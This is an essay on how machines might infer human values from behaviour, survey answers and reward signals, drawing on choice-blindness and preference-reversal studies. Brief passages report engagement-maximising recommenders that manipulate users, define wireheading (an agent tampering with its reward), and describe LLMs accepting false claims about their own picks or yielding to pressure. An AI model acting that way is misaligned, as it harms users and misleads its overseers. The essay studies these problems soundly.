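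Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues built their agents to maximise a weighted sum of the values, and the program assumed that agents do this. It also worked from the agents' complete policies instead of a limited sample of journeys. The experiments therefore show that the inference can succeed when its assumption about how agents choose is true, but not that the assumption is true of people. The method has not yet been tested on real data about sequences of decisions.

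A companion paper, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), extends the approach to groups with different priorities. It uses comparisons between courses of action, partly because rewards learned from behaviour alone may identify the best course but fail to rank the others. The program sorted 15 simulated firefighters and 28 simulated drivers into groups, each with its own weights. A group's weights matched its members' preferences in 96.8 per cent of comparisons for the firefighters and 90.8 per cent for the drivers, against 92.2 and 89.0 per cent for an existing method. The drivers' idea of comfort was harder to learn, with about 75 per cent agreement. These agents, too, answered according to fixed weights, so their preferences were much more consistent than people's.

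### When a system optimises what people click on

Recommendation systems already act on inferences from behaviour, and their mistakes affect what people see every day. Gorman and Armstrong built a simulation to show how a system can serve people worse as it learns to predict them better. Each day the system picks one of 1,000 videos for a user. Five numbers describe how well a video matches what she enjoys, and five describe how well its tricks, such as cliff-hangers, match her weaknesses. The probability that she watches to the end is exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²), where Δ_R is the mismatch with her preferences and Δ_p is the mismatch with her weaknesses. She gains 10 − 100Δ_R² from watching and 0 from doing something else.

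A system that maximises completed views picks a video with Δ_R² = 0.1 and perfectly chosen tricks over one with Δ_R² = 0.02 and poorly matched tricks (Δ_p² = 0.5). The viewer has about a 90 per cent chance of finishing the first video and only a 59 per cent chance of finishing the second, but she gains nothing from the first and 8 from the second.

Across 150 simulated users, a system that knew everything about them and maximised views got them to finish an average of about 77 per cent of the videos, and left them at an average of about −2.4. A system that always chose the video they would like best got them to finish only 46 per cent, but left them at about +3. Systems that started out knowing less drifted towards −2.4 as they learned. The figures depend on the formula that Gorman and Armstrong chose, so they can't be used to estimate the size of the effect on any real platform. The simulation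 does show that more accurate knowledge of behaviour doesn't by itself bring a system closer to what people value.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, looked for such a gap on Twitter. They registered their plan in advance and compared the posts selected by Twitter's ranking algorithm with those users would have seen in reverse chronological order. The algorithm ranked posts by engagement, such as clicks and replies. It amplified emotionally charged posts that were hostile to a political out-group, and users said these posts made them feel worse about that group. Users also did not prefer the political posts the algorithm selected.

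This is better evidence than a simulation could give that what people engage with differs from what they say they prefer, at least for political posts on one platform. It doesn't show which is closer to what people value. Some users may enjoy arguments and be embarrassed to admit it, which would make engagement the better guide to their values, but confirming this would require evidence other than a record of clicks.

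Milli and colleagues also explored ranking posts by users' stated preferences instead of their clicks. This reduced angry, partisan and hostile content, but it may also have shown people more of what they already agreed with.

### Signs that an inference has mistaken a habit for a value

An inference about Ana is suspect if a slight change to an unmeasured assumption would reverse its conclusion. In the discount-rate example, the feed comes out ahead if she gives tomorrow more than about 31 per cent of its full weight, and sleep does if she gives it less. The log doesn't support either conclusion until someone knows which side of that threshold she is on.

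Another sign is that Ana's choices change a great deal when only the presentation of the options changes. Suppose the company turns off autoplay, and her late evenings fall from 8 in 10 to 3 in 10. With β equal to 1, we would infer from the first figure that she prefers the feed by 1.39, and from the second that she prefers sleep by ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85. The videos are the same, so unless she values not having to press a button, a large part of the supposed value was an effect of autoplay.

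People also take steps against their own habits. Ana might leave her phone in the kitchen, or pay for an app that blocks the feed. These choices also belong in the log, and they are hard to explain with a reward function that gives the feed a high value. They are not conclusive, since she could be making them to please someone else.

A habit tends to continue after it stops being worthwhile. If Ana's feed runs out of new videos and she keeps scrolling through old ones without finishing them, it seems doubtful that she values them. Gorman and Armstrong mention a related case, "negative engagement", in which people click more because they can't find what they want. An algorithm that treats those clicks as approval will make what they want harder to find.

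The system may also have partly caused the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and then infers from their purchases that they really like the products. If Ana rarely stayed up before the feed began to adapt to her, her recent evenings are weak evidence of a value she already held. An assistant could compare them with her evenings before then, or with her evenings during a few weeks when the feed doesn't adapt.

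Some habits do express values, and the same checks can show this. If Ana stays up only when her brother has sent new clips and stops once she has seen them, whether or not the next video starts by itself, her eight evenings look much more like a choice to keep him company.

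## Asking people what they value

The assistant could also ask Ana. Its designers would then have to assume that people who say they value something usually do. Psychologists have tested assumptions like this since the 1970s. Some of their results are alarming, but they concern several different abilities, and a machine can learn what people value even if people lack some of these abilities.

### Explaining a choice

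Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe two surveys in which passers-by in shops judged the quality of clothes. In one, 378 people compared four nightgowns. In the other, 52 people compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings, and chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position when interviewers asked for their reasons, and almost everyone denied that it had played a part when asked directly.

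In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Across eight such tasks, the pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers ("Tide" here) from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students remembered the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying, for example, that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it. When the experimenters asked specifically about the pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably affected their answers. Even these reports were unreliable, because for some answers many more students reported an influence than had probably been influenced.

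Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain their choices much as an onlooker would, by considering what might plausibly lead someone to choose that way. This often gives the right answer. Someone who puts on a coat because she is cold will say so, since cold is easy to notice and a plausible reason. People go wrong when the real cause is hard to notice or seems absurd, such as a stocking's position in a row. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they looked for situations in which people would be wrong, so their studies can't show how often this happens in general. They add that their own predictions were no more accurate than the participants' reports.

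*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that people who use the stocking experiments to discredit introspection have misidentified what introspection is about. The argument has some merit. A shopper can know that she prefers the right-hand pair without knowing what caused the preference, and a machine may need only her preference. But if she says the pair felt softer, and the machine infers that she values softness, it may choose badly for her next time. The experiments therefore give more reason to distrust people's explanations than their rankings.

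### Defending a choice they did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, tested whether people would notice being given the option they had rejected. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a hidden second card to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked the participant to explain the choice.

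Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13 per cent) at the time. Even when the faces were fairly dissimilar and people could look for as long as they liked, they noticed no more than 27 per cent. The overall figure was at most 26 per cent, including cases where people said afterwards that they had noticed something. Johansson and colleagues call the effect choice blindness.

Three raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between those explanations and the rest. Some explanations given after a swap fit only the new photograph, such as praise for dark hair from someone who had chosen a blonde woman. Others fit only the original, such as praise for a smile from someone holding a picture of a solemn face. The first kind is clearly made up, but the second suggests that people can fail to notice a swap and still remember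 something of what they liked.

Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, got similar results with jam and tea. Participants tasted or smelled two varieties and chose one. The experimenters then secretly switched the contents and asked participants to explain their choice while sampling it again. Participants detected no more than a third of the switches, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

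These experiments show that people keep poor track of some choices, but the participants may still have had a preference when they chose. They had little reason to suspect a trick, and little depended on which face or jam they got.

### Reversed moral opinions

Moral opinions are a harder test, since people are supposed to care about them. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, recruited 160 people walking through a park. One group rated 12 general moral principles from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). The other group rated 12 statements on issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the government should be forbidden to monitor e-mail and internet traffic on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism.

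The participants then turned back to the first page and explained three of their ratings. A slip of paper holding some of the original statements had stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing reversed versions underneath. For example, "forbidden" had become "permitted", while the participant's rating stayed the same. Two of the three statements they discussed were reversed.

Participants noticed about 41 per cent of the reversals at once, and usually thought they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. Sixty-nine per cent of participants accepted at least one reversal. Three raters read transcripts of the explanations without knowing the original ratings. They unanimously judged 53 per cent of participants to have argued for the opposite of their original opinion at least once.

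People missed reversals of strong opinions as well as lukewarm ones. On average, the missed reversals moved a person's position by 4.4 points on the nine-point scale. People were more likely to notice a reversal when their rating was more extreme, but they still missed 31.4 per cent when they had marked 1 or 9. Those who described their moral opinions as strong in general noticed no more reversals than others, but politically active people noticed more of those on current issues.

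Hall and colleagues consider two ways to explain the results away. One is that an opinion is not real if its owner will argue for the opposite a moment later, but this would mean that about half the Swedish population has no opinion on the most visible moral issues of the day. The other is that the rating scale failed to capture people's true opinions, but many participants defended the reversed opinion convincingly.

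A third explanation seems better for at least some of the statements. The surveillance statement makes people weigh privacy against safety, and someone who cares about both can sincerely argue for either side. The reversal changes how she supposedly weighed them, but she may value privacy as much as before. If so, the experiment shows that a single rating is poor evidence of how someone trades off two values. The experiment is much weaker evidence that she lacks either value.

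### When choices and prices disagree

A person's ranking of two options can also depend on the format of the question. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, used pairs of bets with nearly equal average payoffs. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1, for an average of $3.95. The riskier bet gave a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2, for an average of $3.94.

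In the first experiment, 173 students chose between a safer bet and a long shot in each pair. After about an hour of other work, they imagined owning each bet and named the lowest price they would sell it for. Of the students, 127 priced the long shot higher in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet.

Suppose one of them chose the safer bet, but her lowest selling price was $3.80 for that bet and $7 for the long shot. If those prices are sincere, the long shot is worth $7 to her and the safer bet only $3.80, so she should have chosen the long shot. No utility function can reproduce both her choice and her prices.

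In one further experiment, people named the highest price they would pay for a bet. In another, people made each choice and named each price three times, with reminders of their earlier answers, and then played the bets for real winnings.

| Experiment | People | Priced the long shot higher after choosing the safer bet | Priced the safer bet higher after choosing the long shot |
|---|---|---|---|
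| Selling prices, imaginary bets | 173 | 83% | 6% |
| Buying prices, imaginary bets | 66 | 51% | 27% |
| Selling prices, real bets | 14 | 56% | 11% |

Most reversals went one way, whereas careless answers would produce them in both directions about equally often. To explain this, Lichtenstein and Slovic propose that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards for the odds and the possible loss, usually by too little. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point. In the second experiment, the amount people could win affected only the prices they gave, and the amount they could lose affected only their choices.

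The reversals were not a sign of indifference either. In the first experiment, students rated how strongly they preferred each bet they chose, from 1 (slightly) to 4 (very strongly). When they chose the safer bet, the average rating was 3.10 if they later reversed and 3.06 if they did not. Asking people how sure they were would not have identified the unreliable answers.

In Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, casino patrons in Las Vegas showed the same pattern, so it isn't limited to students. Collins and James (2015) recount that the economists David Grether and Charles Plott varied the method in 1979 and still found the effect, and that Cox and Grether made it less common in 1996. The effect therefore depends partly on conditions that an experimenter can change.

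### Whether the question creates the preference

Slovic and Lichtenstein later helped to establish the view that people partly construct their preferences when asked for them, instead of recalling stable ones. On the weak version of this view, a person may work out a preference from lasting concerns, with the question affecting how much weight each one gets. Similarly, someone asked how many windows her house has will probably count them in her head, constructing the answer on the spot from windows that were already there. On the strong version, there are no lasting concerns behind the preference.

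The gambling experiments fit the weak version well. People wanted to win money and avoid losing it throughout, and the format changed how much they attended to each. The strong version is more plausible for some of the choices between faces and between jams. It could also be true of political issues a person has hardly thought about.

Asking people what they prefer can also change their later preferences. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) reports that when people in such experiments are given the option they rejected as if they had chosen it, they can show a stronger preference for it within seconds. So a person who later gives the same answer may be doing so because of the earlier question.

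Most of this research concerns trivial choices. In the moral survey, strong opinions gave people some protection, but not much. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* found that young people were no better at noticing swaps when the choices were more relevant to themselves. But defending a position on surveillance for a minute in a park is very different from giving up a career or a friendship. None of these experiments reversed a commitment around which someone had organised her life, and people would presumably notice if an experimenter told them they had chosen to give up their children.

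Broad values could also be steady even if individual answers are not. Schwartz holds that they stay fairly fixed in adults, and questionnaires measure them by averaging several answers. Suppose the answers to any two questions about security have a correlation of only 0.2. The correlation between the averages of two sets of k such questions is then

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r),

where r is the correlation between single questions. With 20 questions in each set, this gives 4/4.8, or about 0.83. The averages agree well because random errors in the answers tend to cancel out. Errors that all the questions share do not cancel, so a questionnaire that always makes security sound admirable could give a stable but exaggerated score.

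This arithmetic shows that Schwartz's claim is compatible with choice blindness, but it doesn't show that the claim is true. Researchers can test the claim only by asking the same people again after months or years, because an experiment that reverses an answer within minutes can't show how stable a broad value is over that time.

It is also unclear how well such values predict behaviour. Hall and colleagues note that psychologists have long worried about how often people's words fail to predict their actions. Nisbett and Wilson looked at experiments that had changed people's feelings about things like electric shocks and snakes, and found that the correlation between reports and behaviour was close to zero in all five experiments for which they obtained it.

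However, those reports concerned feelings that an experimenter had just altered, and the behaviour took place at about the same time, so they are poor evidence about whether a lasting value predicts conduct over a year. To test that, researchers would have to combine many actions, just as they combine many answers, because someone who values security may skip one insurance payment and still be careful with money nearly all the time.

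### People who rate AI answers

These problems might matter a lot for chatbots, because developers train them on people's choices between pairs of answers. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, adapted the face experiment to chatbot answers. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs. For four of the pairs, Wu presented the rejected answer on the next page as the person's choice and asked them to justify it.

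The raters reported only 18 of the 200 swaps (9 per cent), and 39 of the 50 raters reported none. One rater picked an answer that explained Lucifer's link with the planet Venus. The rater then saw an answer that claimed Lucifer was a planet, and praised it as specific and accurate.

As with the faces, raters often gave reasons that fitted the answer they had picked rather than the one on the screen. This happened in 34.5 per cent of the swapped cases. In another 21 per cent, the reasons fitted the new answer, and in 35.5 per cent they were too vague to assign to either. LLMs did most of this sorting, with a manual check, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

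Wu argues that raters who don't notice when their pick has been swapped corrupt the training signal. That doesn't follow for ordinary rating work, where the platform records the pick at once and nobody replaces it. A rater who would defend either answer might still pick the same one every time. Showing her the same pair again later would test this, but Wu leaves such retests to future research.

A more direct reason for concern is that the raters agreed with the existing labels on only 56.1 per cent of these pairs, when chance would give 50 per cent. Wu also reports agreement of about 63 per cent between researchers and raters for the whole dataset, and infers that 10 to 15 per cent of its labels are noise. That estimate looks too low, because two people who each independently give the wrong answer 25 per cent of the time would agree in 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5 per cent of cases. Some of the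 disagreement may not be error, since people can want different things from a chatbot.

Wu also cites recent studies in which simple changes to the wording or display shifted raters' preferences. This effect is closer to the gambling experiments, and more serious for training than a rater forgetting a pick, because it changes the pick itself. Collecting more ratings with the same display would not remove it.

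To see how much bad labels matter, Wu trained scoring networks on data in which some labels were deliberately swapped. Swapping 10 per cent of the labels lowered the smaller network's accuracy in predicting labels by only 0.9 percentage points, and swapping 30 per cent lowered it by 4.5 points. But the average gap between its scores for the better and worse answers halved when about 16 per cent of the labels were swapped. In the larger network, the gap halved at about 33 per cent. Swapping the labels on the closest 30 per cent of pairs nearly destroyed the signal in both networks. A developer who checked only accuracy could miss serious damage, especially if raters waver most on close pairs.

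Replacing the raters with LLMs would not obviously help. Wu falsely told 15 models, none of them among the strongest of late 2026, that they had picked the other answer. Nine almost always corrected the claim. But one of these nine, DeepSeek-R1, accepted 51.7 per cent of the false claims, up from 1.5 per cent, when its earlier reply contained only its pick and no reasons. When the typical model was told its actual pick but urged to reconsider, it gave in about 91 per cent of the time.

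### Better questions and repeat tests

No single question format in these experiments is safe to rely on. Selling prices exaggerate the appeal of a large prize. Buying prices do so less, but choices have other biases. A machine should therefore ask in at least two formats that are likely to err in different ways, and trust a ranking more if the answers agree. Choices and prices agreed in about 54 per cent of cases in Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, and in about 63 per cent in the experiment with real bets. The rule would leave many questions open, but that could be better than accepting a wrong ranking.

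Asking about several concrete cases is better than asking for one general rating, because random errors partly cancel. The questioner should vary the order of the options, so that a tendency to favour the last one isn't mistaken for a value. An "undecided" option lets people without an opinion say so instead of inventing one. Wu also suggests having people state their criteria before they answer. This could make answers more consistent, though people may choose criteria that sound good.

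Repeating a question can help to separate a value that a person already had from one that the question produced:

| Test | If she already had the value | If the question produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Ask again weeks later, without a reminder | The answer stays much the same | The answer may change for no clear reason |
| Switch from a rating to choices with real costs | The ranking survives | The ranking changes with the format |
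| Ask her to rate the opposite statement | Agreement turns into disagreement | She may agree with both |
| Look at records from before the first question | They show signs of the value | They show no sign of it |

Asking the same question again is the weakest of these tests, because a biased format can produce the same bias every time. In the first gambling experiment, 70 per cent of students never priced the safer bet above the long shot, and repeating the pricing task might well have given the same result. Earlier records are useful because no question could have influenced them. A changed answer does not always mean the question was faulty, since the person may have learned something in the meantime.

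Secretly reversing someone's answers, as Hall and colleagues did, would be a more demanding test. But an assistant that did this would deceive its user and might change the value it was trying to measure. It can get some of the same information openly by showing her the arguments for the other side and asking again a few days later.

Ana's remark that she values her sleep is good evidence if she also chooses sleep over videos in a range of concrete cases, gives similar answers a month later, and was trying to get to bed earlier before anyone asked. If she ranks sleep first only when asked how important it is, and ranks the feed first whenever sleep would mean giving something up, the assistant should not lock the feed based on that remark.

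## How people find out what they value

Ana could answer every question about her sleep sincerely and still be wrong. She might give up the feed for three weeks and then say, "I thought I wanted those videos, but I don't miss them." People say similar things about jobs, hobbies and marriages, and they sound as if they have discovered something. A discovery needs evidence, and it isn't obvious what could count as evidence about one's own values.

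AI alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell proposed an answer in two 2024 posts. The first post starts from the is-ought gap and suggests that the brain's reward signals give people evidence about what they value. They use "reward signal" to mean roughly whatever in the brain makes an experience feel good or bad. Someone who enjoys a new food raises her estimate of how much she values it, much as she would revise a belief about the weather after looking outside. She can also revise the estimate by inference, without any new feeling, if she already values health and learns that the food is healthy.

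On this account, reward signals are evidence about an agent's values rather than the values themselves, just as a thermometer reading is evidence about the temperature. An agent that wanted only high rewards would tamper with the signal if it could, which researchers call "wireheading". This is like holding a thermometer over a flame to get a high reading. An agent that uses rewards to learn what it values has no reason to do this, because a faked reward would mislead it.

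### Explaining a reward away

A reward is poor evidence of a value if something other than that value produced it. Lorell illustrates this with a wet pavement. Either rain or a sprinkler that comes on at random could have wetted it. Someone who sees the wet pavement thinks rain more likely than before. If she then learns that the sprinkler was on, she should think rain less likely, because the sprinkler accounts for the water.

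The main example in the posts is escamoles, a dish of ant larvae. A diner enjoys them, then learns what they are and feels disgusted. She may really be against eating larvae, or she may have an automatic aversion to insects in her mouth. Suppose she initially gives the first explanation a probability of 20 per cent and the second 50 per cent, and the two are independent. Suppose also that either one always causes disgust and nothing else does. The probability of disgust is then 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. Once she feels it, the probability that she is really against eating larvae rises to 0.2/0.6, or about 33 per cent.

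She then remembers that she flinches even from plastic insects, and becomes certain that she has the aversion. With the aversion, she would have felt disgust whatever her values were, so the probability that she is against eating larvae falls back to 20 per cent. In real cases, the aversion might not always produce disgust by itself. If it did so only 80 per cent of the time, but she always felt disgust when she was also against eating larvae, the probability would be 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8), or about 24 per cent, so her disgust would still be weak evidence of her values.

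The second post, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, treats the rush from a drug in the same way. If the left half of a television screen turns blue, viewers conclude that the set is broken, not that half of the object on the screen has become a blue square. Similarly, someone who knows that drugs produce rushes can conclude that the drug has interfered with her rewards and that her values haven't changed.

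### Facts about a fictional character

If people have beliefs about their values, those beliefs should be about something. Wentworth and Lorell compare that something to a fictional character. Harry Potter has a scar on his forehead, and a reader who denies it is wrong, although no such boy exists. The idea of a single boy is useful because it makes many pages and film scenes easier to summarise and predict.

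Wentworth and Lorell claim that a person's values are real to the extent that her reward signals can be summarised compactly as the product of one consistent valuation. Suppose that most of Ana's good and bad feelings over a year fit the summary "rest matters, her brother's company matters more, and videos matter little in themselves". She would then have those values, even if she had never put them into words. If no summary were much shorter than a complete list of her feelings, she would have no values to discover. Wentworth and Lorell accept that this is possible, and they offer no measurements to show otherwise.

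They also use the comparison to distinguish a change in values from a change in beliefs about values. A viewer who notices a mark on an object in a video can go back and see that it was there all along. Similarly, someone who thought she wanted power at almost any price may find that she is squeamish about trampling on other people, and realise that she always would have been. She has learned something about her values. But if her rewards were consistently of one kind before she had children and of another kind afterwards, her values have changed.

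### Objections in the comments

One commenter imagined a sadist who feels good whenever he hurts somebody, but who rejects cruelty and avoids it. Lorell replied that if the sadist is sure he is wired to enjoy hurting people, his enjoyment is weaker evidence that he values it. This is right, but as with the larvae, explaining the feeling away at most returns him to his earlier estimate of whether he values cruelty. Evidence that he doesn't value it would have to come from something else, such as his distress when he thinks about his victims.

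Another commenter pointed out that some drug users don't regard the rush as interference; they say the drug is wonderful and plan to take it again. The reply was that a person's picture of the world includes herself, so she can value the drug and separately value or disvalue being someone who pursues it. That describes both kinds of drug user, but it doesn't determine whether either is right.

The posts' own examples raise a similar difficulty. The posts count the effects of pregnancy on a person's rewards as a change in her values, but the effects of a drug as a fault in the signal. Both are physical changes that alter what feels good, and duration doesn't separate them, because addiction is also long-lasting. Most people would still treat the two differently, and a third commenter suggested that people recognise some changes as legitimate, such as the arrival of sexual desire at puberty,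 and others as not, such as heroin addiction. If so, they are using a standard that the reward signals don't contain, and a machine would need the same standard before it could dismiss any signal as faulty.

In another objection, someone loses all her reward signals and receives a device for programming new ones. She could restore her old excitement and disgust or invent new reactions. Since she would be creating the evidence herself, it seems she could no longer learn her values from it. But the commenter's intuition was that her life would not become pointless, which suggests that values don't depend only on rewards.

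*Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* replies that she would still have stored estimates of what she values, and could use them to restore the old signals. Similarly, an engineer might rebuild a wiped database from a temporary copy, even though the database is the authority in normal use. This is a fair account of an emergency, but people also adjust their rewards in ordinary life, for example by training themselves to enjoy exercise. In those cases the estimate guides the reward, and it is less clear which is the authority.

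### Reward as a kind of perception

A standard reinforcement learning program learns from its reward and also tries to maximise it. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, the philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2026) argues that people learn from reward signals but pursue something else, which he calls "basic value". This is a hidden quantity that their minds try to estimate, using reward signals as information about it. He compares this to the way light on the retina helps someone judge how far away a tree is, although her judgement is about the tree and not her retina.

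He rejects two simpler views. The first is that innate signals from food, sex and injury are themselves the goal. Science and love would then be only means to those signals, and the best life would consist of pressing a button that produced them. People regard compulsive scrolling as a disorder because it resembles pressing such a button. The second view is that the goal is whatever people have come to want for its own sake, such as their children's happiness. This makes it hard to explain how they learned to want it, since learning already needs a goal.

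An inaccurate signal can still be useful if its errors average out. Suppose the basic value of vegetables to someone is 2 and that of sweets is 1. If vegetables give her rewards of 1.5 and 2.5 equally often, she will eventually estimate their value correctly. If sweets always give her a reward of 3, eating more of them only makes her more confident in a wrong estimate. De Font-Reaulx gives a similar case, in which the real target is healthy eating but the signal responds to sugar, and he accepts that learning then fails.

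Basic value never changes on de Font-Reaulx's account, whereas Wentworth and Lorell allow values to change when rewards do. If a new parent stops caring about promotion, de Font-Reaulx would say she has a better estimate of basic value, while Wentworth and Lorell would say her values may have changed. The same record of her feelings could fit both views. De Font-Reaulx also leaves open whether anything in the world makes an estimate of basic value accurate. Until someone answers that question, it is hard to know what it means for a reward to be misleading.

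### What brain research adds

Dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells, provides the best-known link between these ideas and the brain. As de Font-Reaulx notes, Schultz, Dayan and Montague argued in 1997 that dopamine activity encodes an error in the prediction of reward. In the usual formula,

δ = [r + V(s′)] − V(s),

V(s) is the value an animal currently assigns to a situation, r is the reward it receives next, V(s′) is the value of the situation that follows, and δ is the error. The animal then adds δ to V(s), or a fraction of δ if the animal learns more slowly.

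Suppose a mouse hears a sound and then gets cheese worth 1. If all values start at 0, the error is 1, and the sound takes on a value of 1. The next time, the mouse expects the cheese, so the error is 1 − 1 = 0. If the cheese then fails to appear, the error is −1. A large dopamine response therefore shows that something was better than expected, not that it matters a great deal.

De Font-Reaulx also cites converging evidence that simple representations of expected value in the brain steer behaviour. An observer who could read them could better predict what Ana will do, but could not tell from them alone whether she values something or only craves it. The ping that announces a new video can acquire a high expected value by the same process as a message from her brother, and both would then influence her choice.

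Some kinds of tampering might be detectable. If a drug kept the error at 1 however well the mouse predicted the drug, the estimated value would keep rising to 2, 3, 4 and so on, whereas the value of the sound that precedes the cheese stops at 1. This follows from the formula, not from observations of addicts, and it wouldn't help identify tampering that causes a craving that levels off.

Even a perfect record of rewards needs interpretation. A commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's second post mentioned rats that find salt unpleasant until they are starved of it, then find it rewarding. The rats may have changed what they value, or they may have valued a healthy balance of salt all along. A reply suggested preferring whichever description summarises the rewards better. That seems sensible for salt, but is much harder to apply to Ana, whose feelings depend on her job, her brother and what she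 thinks of herself.

### Values in the way people divide their options

Reward may not be the only place to look for a person's values. Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, describes Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. She no longer believes she should keep meat and dairy apart, but when she plans lunch she still asks herself, "Should I have meat or dairy?" Asking that can lead to a different meal than asking, "Should I have something spicy?" Aronowitz argues that Masha still partly holds her old values, because they survive in how she divides her possibilities.

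The way a machine divides up the world can be evidence of its goals even when nobody can see its rewards. Aronowitz imagines machines that work in hedge mazes. One that trims the hedges has to represent their height, while one that only finds its way out can manage with a floor plan. An observer who knew which features each machine represents, and something about the mazes and the machines' limits, could guess which machine does which job. Many reward functions would remain possible, but others would give a machine no reason to divide the world as it does.

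Aronowitz relies partly on research into how people split events into parts. In one study, French and German speakers watched a video and pressed a key whenever they thought a new event had begun. The French speakers were more likely to press it when someone changed direction, which matches a difference in how the two languages describe movement. This shows that people's divisions have sources other than their current rewards. It also shows that a division need not express a value, since French speakers presumably don't care more about changes of direction than German speakers do. Aronowitz could find no study of whether people's former values still affect how they divide events.

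It is therefore hard to show that such divisions are part of what Masha values. She might ask about meat and dairy purely out of habit, as someone might keep reaching for a light switch that has been moved. The weaker claim that such divisions are evidence of what a person values is more plausible, and it would be enough for an assistant. If Ana divides her evenings by whether her brother has sent something, rather than into feed and sleep, she has given a clue about what she uses the feed for.

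### Experiences that change what people care about

People learn about their values by drawing conclusions from their experiences, but some experiences also change the person drawing the conclusions. In *Précis of “Transformative Experience”* (2019), the philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches someone what it is like, which she could only learn by having it, and also changes what she cares about or how she defines herself. Tasting durian, an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, can teach someone what it is like without changing her in either of these ways. Paul's main real-life example of a transformative experience is having a child.

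People can't know what parenthood will be like for them until they have a child, and by then they may judge it by different preferences. Paul also considers an offer to become a vampire. All the vampires recommend it, but the change may have altered their standards as well as their lives. Paul suggests that instead of trying to imagine what such an experience would be like, people should decide whether they want to find out for its own sake. She thinks people discover who they are through these experiences and also form themselves in response.

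Critics reply that people can know more in advance than Paul allows. For example, someone who has brought up a much younger sibling knows a good deal about being a parent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, Paul answers that parenthood may not be transformative for that person, because the relevant change has already happened. *Expecting the Unexpected* (2015) argues that people can estimate the value of an experience without knowing what it is like. For example, it is reasonable to look into a mystery box if everyone who looks is glad they did.

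An assistant with records of many parents could make such estimates, but it would need to know which parents resemble Ana. In the encyclopedia's invented example, half of all mothers call childbirth miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who doesn't know whether she will decline one can't simply rely on the figure for all mothers. Paul would add that even an accurate forecast leaves out Ana's own assessment of the life she is choosing. That matters if Ana wants to make the choice herself, but the forecast can still be useful to her.

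Being glad afterwards is also weak evidence of what someone valued before. Suppose a lawyer has a child and says she has discovered that family matters more to her than work. If she had always felt flat after winning in court and cheerful after weekends with her nephews, "discovered" is probably the right word. If she had loved the work until the birth and then lost interest within a month, the experience more likely gave her a new value. Both could be partly true. An assistant that had followed her earlier preferences would have made a mistake only in the first case.

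### Working towards a new value

People sometimes work to acquire a value they don't yet fully grasp, instead of waiting for experience to change them. Agnes Callard (2018) studies this process, which she calls aspiration, in *The Problem of Self-Creation*. For example, a student takes a music class because she wants to learn to love music, and she may have to promise herself chocolate to get through a symphony. A classmate who wants only a good grade might do the same, but unlike her, he would happily accept the grade without the music.

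Callard raises a paradox, adapted from Galen Strawson, about how anyone could learn to value something new. If the new value follows from values the student already has, she is only working out what she valued all along. If it doesn't, acquiring it seems to be something that happens to her rather than something she does. Callard's solution is that the student's present efforts succeed or fail by the standards of the music lover she is trying to become, whom she so far understands only dimly. *Proleptic Reasons* concludes that learning to value something new can't be analysed as satisfying values one already has. If that is right, a machine that reasoned only from the student's current desires would misunderstand why she is listening.

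In *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, Katsafanas (2019) doubts that such cases need a special kind of reason. He once hated running, but liked being outdoors, clearing his mind and meeting a challenge. He made himself run, and as it became easier he noticed new things to enjoy, until he loved running for its own sake. At every stage he had ordinary reasons to run, and he gained more of them over time. The music student can likewise say that music seems valuable to her, and can point to people she admires who love it.

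Katsafanas seems right about the reasons, and this helps value learning because reasons like these are available before the new value has formed. But Callard's emphasis on work helps distinguish aspiration from drift. She says other people can help someone acquire a value, but typically only if that person takes part. A feed that slowly strengthens Ana's taste for it may also produce a later self who approves of the result, but Ana did nothing to become that person and may have tried to avoid it.

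### What a machine could observe

An assistant could therefore look for evidence that a log of Ana's midnight choices leaves out, such as how she feels the next day. If she regrets her ordinary late nights but never those she spent watching her brother's clips, the two choices probably reflect different values. The assistant could also note which options she considers before she chooses, which shortcuts she refuses, and what she says when she changes her mind about herself.

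These are still behaviour in the broad sense that Armstrong and Mindermann used for their impossibility result, so the assistant has to assume, for instance, that Ana's regrets usually reflect what she felt. Measuring her reward signals directly would add information that watching her could not, because two people who acted identically in every situation could have different signals. But interpreting the signals would still require assumptions. An observer who calls a signal positive because it makes Ana repeat what she did is again assuming that what people are drawn to repeat is a guide to what they value, which is what is in doubt with the feed. The observer would also have to decide which signals to discount.

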